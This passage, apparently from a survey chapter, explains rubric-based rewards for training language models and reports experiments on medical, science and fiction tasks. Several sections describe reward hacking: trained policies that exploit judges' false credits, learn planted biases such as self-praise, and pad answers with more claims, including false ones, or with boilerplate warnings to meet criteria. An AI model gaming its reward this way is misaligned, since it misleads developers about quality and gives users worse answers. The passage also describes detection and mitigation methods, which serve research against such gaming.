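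The researchers' recorded discussions show why a better judge might not be enough. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently, so both could be right by their own standards. In the largest group, 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. An experiment could settle some of these, but only after someone had chosen the proposal and carried it out.

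Models look much stronger where researchers can measure the outcome. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems and measured how efficiently they used experiments to reach a good result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempts to reach the same score. TasteVal tests how well a model designs experiments for a given problem, whereas TASTE tests how well it judges which proposal is worth pursuing, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Part of the gap on TASTE may also arise because it is hard to predict what these particular researchers prefer.

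## Rubrics in place of correctness labels

A preference label doesn't show why the judge preferred one reply to the other. A rubric makes the reasons explicit by splitting the judgement into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, and an analytic rubric scores several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, and these are the closest of the three to correctness labels.

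In the earlier restaurant example, the user wanted a table for four on Friday and asked about parking. Suppose the assistant now books the right table but replies only, "You have a table for four on Friday."

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant books a table for four on Friday | 5 | Yes |
| The reply answers the question about parking | 3 | No |
| The reply is no longer than two sentences | 2 | Yes |

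Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a reward for reinforcement learning. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 when reply $y$ to prompt $x$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The booking reply gets (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. The unmet criterion works as a local error label because it marks the reply as wrong only about parking. Nobody has to list every good reply, because any clear answer about parking would meet the criterion.

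Adding up the weights discards some of this information. A long reply that makes the booking but ignores the parking question scores 0.5, and so does a short reply that explains the parking but books nothing. GRPO receives only the total, so the training update doesn't depend on which requirements the reply missed.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion. For Natalia's problem, that criterion would be "the final answer is 72", with a weight of 1. The formula is the same, but a program can check this criterion, while most criteria for open-ended replies need a language model to judge them.

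### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

To test the idea, Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, each with a reference answer. OpenAI models used each reference answer to write a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 and 4 for explaining the caution. An answer that stopped at 780 would earn only the 5 points for the formula.

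The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The team tried the weighted sum and a looser version, in which the judge read all the criteria and then gave one score from 1 to 10. The looser version did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's score without criteria, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

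GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may reflect what the policy had learned about that judge. The smaller gain on GPQA is stronger evidence because GPQA has an answer key.

In a further experiment, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
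| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference was only 0.3 points better than a reference alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge information about what a good answer contains, whether as a reference or a rubric.

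### How far physicians agree on a criterion

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. Its developers also had physicians judge whether replies met 34 widely applicable criteria, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgements.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. The physicians clearly did better than that, but they were far less consistent than an answer key. By HealthBench's own measure, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and a model. A model judge can therefore be about as reliable as a physician here and still make many doubtful judgments.

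Rewriting the criteria would probably not reduce disagreement much. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length of the text together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

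Missing context made more difference. When a conversation left out relevant facts or used ambiguous phrasing, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The same distinction applies to "tu" and "vous", where knowing the listener settles some disputes. But even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the splits remain unexplained.

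### Where the criteria come from

Physicians' time is expensive, so most projects have a model write the criteria. A reference answer can guide the model, but it may cover only a small part of the resulting rubric. For one science question in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has 24 points for things the answer should contain, and the reference directly supports 5 of them.

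Another 4 points go to explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word comes from the question and is apparently a mistake for "emulsifiers". A reply that pointed out the mistake might lose those points, while one that confidently explained immulcifiers would get them.

Without a reference, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about good answers. That knowledge also came from people, but nobody has checked whether it fits the specific question. In the HealthBench experiment, criteria written without references gave a score 3.9 points lower than criteria based on them.

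Preference labels can serve as a check when correctness labels are missing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, show a model two replies and tell it which one people preferred. The model writes criteria to explain the choice. A judge then applies the criteria to the same pair, and if the judge picks the reply people did not prefer, the model revises the criteria. Finally, a program selects criteria that overlap as little as possible in meaning.

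After 70 pairs, the method had produced a stable set of criteria. With these in its prompt, Qwen3-8B chose the better reply 80.91% of the time on RewardBench2, a test for reward models. A specialized reward model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%. But Qwen3-8B already scored about 74% without the criteria, so it had also learned about human judgement from other sources, and the criteria mostly helped it apply that knowledge.

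Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train the model that writes criteria and the model that applies them. Their system, Rubric-ARM, takes turns updating the two. For each pair of replies, the reward is

$$R(o, o^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o = o^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $o$ is the judge's choice and $o^*$ is the recorded preference. This is RLVR with a preference label as the answer key, and the paper itself calls $o^*$ the ground truth. Rubric-ARM scored 4.7% higher on average than earlier systems on tests of reward models.

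*OpenRubrics* (2025) applies a similar check, keeping a rubric only if it leads to the same choices as the human labels. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to generated images.

These checks test whether a rubric reproduces people's choices without testing whether those choices were good. If the annotators tended to prefer longer replies, a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" would pass partly because it rewards length. But a person can read the criterion and question it, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model.

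Whoever writes the criteria, some human judgement serves as the ground truth. It may be a physician's opinion, the choices someone made when writing a reference answer, an annotator's preference, or the many opinions in a model's training data.

### When the judge credits an unmet criterion

A policy can earn a high rubric score without giving good answers if the judge credits answers for criteria they don't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026).

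They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. During training, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also applied the same criteria to the same answers, but its verdicts did not affect training. On medical answers from Qwen before this training, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B's on 92.1%.

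Every 25 steps, the team counted how many of the policy's apparent gains, meaning criteria it had just started to get credit for, were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

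- The answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts.
- The judge assumed that the answer meant something it hadn't stated.
- The answer covered the right topic but not the specific point.

For the bicarbonate question, the judge might credit an answer with "explains why only a partial correction is safe" when the answer only mentions safety. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same, so the better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

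The grader's initial error rate underestimates the problem, as it did with the verifier that accepted anything containing "python". GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria before training, but the policy then learned to write more of the answers that GPT-4o-mini misjudged.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model before and after training with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models chose between the two answers to each prompt, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

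Because the same three models judged both times, the reversal can't come from a difference in the judges' ability. They also rated five qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones, probably because the rubrics mostly listed things to include. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that rewarded the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

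Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for containing no false statements. A short answer with five of the facts and no false statements scores 6 out of 10. A long answer with eight of the facts and three false statements scores 8, and a fourth false statement would not lower its score.

Nobody can list every way an answer could mislead someone, even though the facts it should contain are easy to list. A policy can also satisfy a safety criterion by adding the same warning to every answer. For example, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes a criterion from the study that requires the answer to tell the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting.

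No person compared the trained and untrained models' answers, so the result depends on model judges. These judges are known to favor long answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones, which makes the result more convincing. The evidence about the cause is weaker. The team didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline disappeared, and ran each training setup only once.

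The result also raises doubts about HealthBench as a test of rubric training. The same medical model's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred its earlier answers. In HealthBench, criteria that reward an answer for including something carry 76.1% of the weight. A model that learns from one rubric to include more can therefore get credit for it on another, which may explain some of the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

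### Reproducing the exploitation with a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy started to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from June 2026, planted one bias at a time. A judge gave each answer an ordinary rubric score, the "clean" score. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature, and the total was

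$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a set format. Suppose a good answer has a clean score of 0.9 and a weaker one has 0.6. If the weaker answer also declares itself excellent, it gets 1.1 and wins.

The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the total score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise.

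In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at about step 116 for particular words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. The team suggests that it starts sooner when good answers already tend to have the rewarded feature. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in others, while self-praise was less common. If this pattern holds more widely, the biases exploited first would be hard to tell apart from quality, but six runs are too few to establish that it does.

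Planting the bias also lets researchers test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log containing only the prompts, answers and total scores, and looks for the step at which exploitation began. The team can then check the step the agent picks against the clean scores.

Mahmoud's team proposed a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric requires, the answers' probabilities with and without the rubric get closer. With the weak judge, they stopped getting closer around when the panel's score peaked, although the judge's score was still rising. This can show when to stop training, but it can't reveal a requirement missing from the rubric, because the comparison uses the same rubric.

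### Better judges and program checks

The simplest fix is a stronger judge. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the loss of overall quality on the seven-point scale from 2.26 points to 0.95 in Mahmoud's medical experiments, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even with this change, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model's science answers only 37.6% of the time. A stronger judge applies the rubric's criteria more accurately, but it can't make up for criteria the rubric omits.

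Strong judges are also expensive, since training needs verdicts on thousands of answers. A program can check some of the criteria instead. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model that answers questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. A judge handles only the criteria that no program can check.

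Their method also gives an answer zero reward if it fails any essential criterion, so minor points can't make up for serious failures. In the restaurant example, a short reply that explains the parking but makes no booking would get 0 instead of 0.5. Across 15 benchmarks, the method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than ordinary RLVR, depending on the training data. Most of the benchmark questions had definite answers, so the gains may not carry over to conversation.

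### Dropping criteria at random

If the rubric never changes, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns the same reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same reduced list, which keeps GRPO's comparison between them fair.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, such as "well organized" and "clearly structured". If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, so a trick that satisfies both would still be rewarded most of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria together.

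The team used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, score answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising and reached 72%. The table compares Claude's scores with and without 50% dropout. "Late score" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

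| Test | Peak, no dropout | Peak, dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late score by 7 points in science and 1.9 in medicine, but it mainly slowed the decline. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5, about 10 points more than the late score with dropout. But a developer needs a better judge to recognize the peak, so dropout helps those who can't consult one often.

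Dropout can't add missing criteria either. On average over many steps, the policy still trains on the original list, so a false statement that no criterion covers carries no penalty.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Finding a rubric's missing criteria requires thinking of bad answers that would pass. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write such answers. In the paper's example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. The model writes an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and this answer gets full marks. A separate judge confirms that the error seriously damages the answer, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

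The team tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers from nine datasets in which one answer is known or judged to be better. The rubrics scored that answer higher 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Rubrics revised with sample answers that weren't deliberate attacks reached only 72.80%. When the team trained three models on the rubrics, their method gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

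This directly addresses the problem of omissions but can't eliminate them, because there is no limit to the false claims a response could make about Paris. It also depends on a judge who can recognize a serious flaw without a criterion for it, so the overall judgement that the rubric was meant to replace is still needed to decide what goes into the rubric.

### Changing the criteria during training

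A criterion can also stop being useful because the policy has mastered it. If every answer in a GRPO group meets it, its points cancel out of the advantages. *RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) replaces such criteria during training. When all the answers to a prompt get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compares the answers for differences in quality that the other criteria miss and writes a new criterion about one of those differences. The judge then rescores the same answers before the policy learns from them.

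The team trained a small Qwen model to write video scripts and scored it on 596 new requests. With fixed rubrics, it averaged 71.98 out of 100. Replacing them with criteria that rewarded good qualities raised the average to 73.96, while criteria that penalized flaws in the current answers raised it to 75.80, 3.82 points above the fixed rubrics. The team suggests that naming a flaw directs the model to a specific problem but leaves the solution open. This is encouraging for tasks with many good outputs, where people may agree more easily on what is wrong with a script than on what the ideal script would be.

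The scores come from twelve fixed questions that GPT-5.4 answered about each script. GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubrics and their replacements, so the policy may have partly learned to produce what GPT-5.4 scores highly. Blind comparisons by people also supported the gain, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole gain.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, begin with one criterion and add another every 100 steps. For each criterion $m$, a judge compares every pair of the $G$ answers to a prompt. An answer's reward $R_i^{(m)}$ is the share of the other answers it beats. When $k$ criteria are in use, with $k$ greater than 1, the total reward is

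$$R_i = \frac{1}{2}R_i^{(k)} + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} R_i^{(m)}.$$

With four criteria, the newest gets half the weight and the others get a sixth each. This lets the policy concentrate on the new criterion without losing what it learned from the earlier ones. The comparisons also avoid the problem of mastered criteria, since one answer can still be better than another when both are good.

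The judge was a fixed copy of the untrained policy, Qwen3-4B. This can work if a model is better at recognizing a good story than at writing one. The team found that stories Qwen picked from several of its own attempts beat its single attempts. After the model trained on short fiction, people preferred its stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 preferred them 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for stories from a model trained by the *Rubrics as Rewards* method. The team also reports a 14.6% improvement on HealthBench.

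The human result is stronger evidence than another rubric score, but it compares the new model only with the untrained one, so it shows that the stories got better without showing that adding criteria gradually was the reason. The advantage over *Rubrics as Rewards* depends on GPT-5.2's evaluation, and the two methods also differ in whether the judge compares answers or scores them one by one.

### Can a rubric capture tone?

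One might object that tone and style can't be itemised. A reply meant to comfort the friend who failed chemistry could name the feeling, acknowledge the work and offer help, and still sound like a form letter. The problem is worse if a policy can meet yes-or-no criteria with surface features. Mahmoud's team notes that headings and heavy formatting can satisfy criteria about style without improving the answer.

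The results in *Rubrics as Rewards* give the objection some support. In the best-performing version, the judge read the criteria and then formed an overall impression, which suggests that the weighted sum missed something. But the judge may simply have weighed the criteria more sensibly than the fixed weights did, and the questions were about medicine and science, where tone matters less.

The fiction experiment tests the objection more directly and counts against its strong form. Its judge only had to pick which of two stories was better in one respect, without defining good style or deciding whether a story had enough of it, and people liked the results. Criteria aimed at flaws may help in a similar way. For example, "The reply turns cheerful straight after bad news" describes a fault of tone that most readers could spot and a writer could fix in many ways.

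Listing tone as a separate criterion in a rubric doesn't make judges agree about it. If a rubric for translating "On verra bien" included "suits a parent talking to a small child", some judges would still accept "Time will tell" and others would reject it. But the rubric would separate that disagreement from the question of whether the translation has the right meaning, so a developer could give the tone criterion a low weight, collect more opinions on it, or leave it out.
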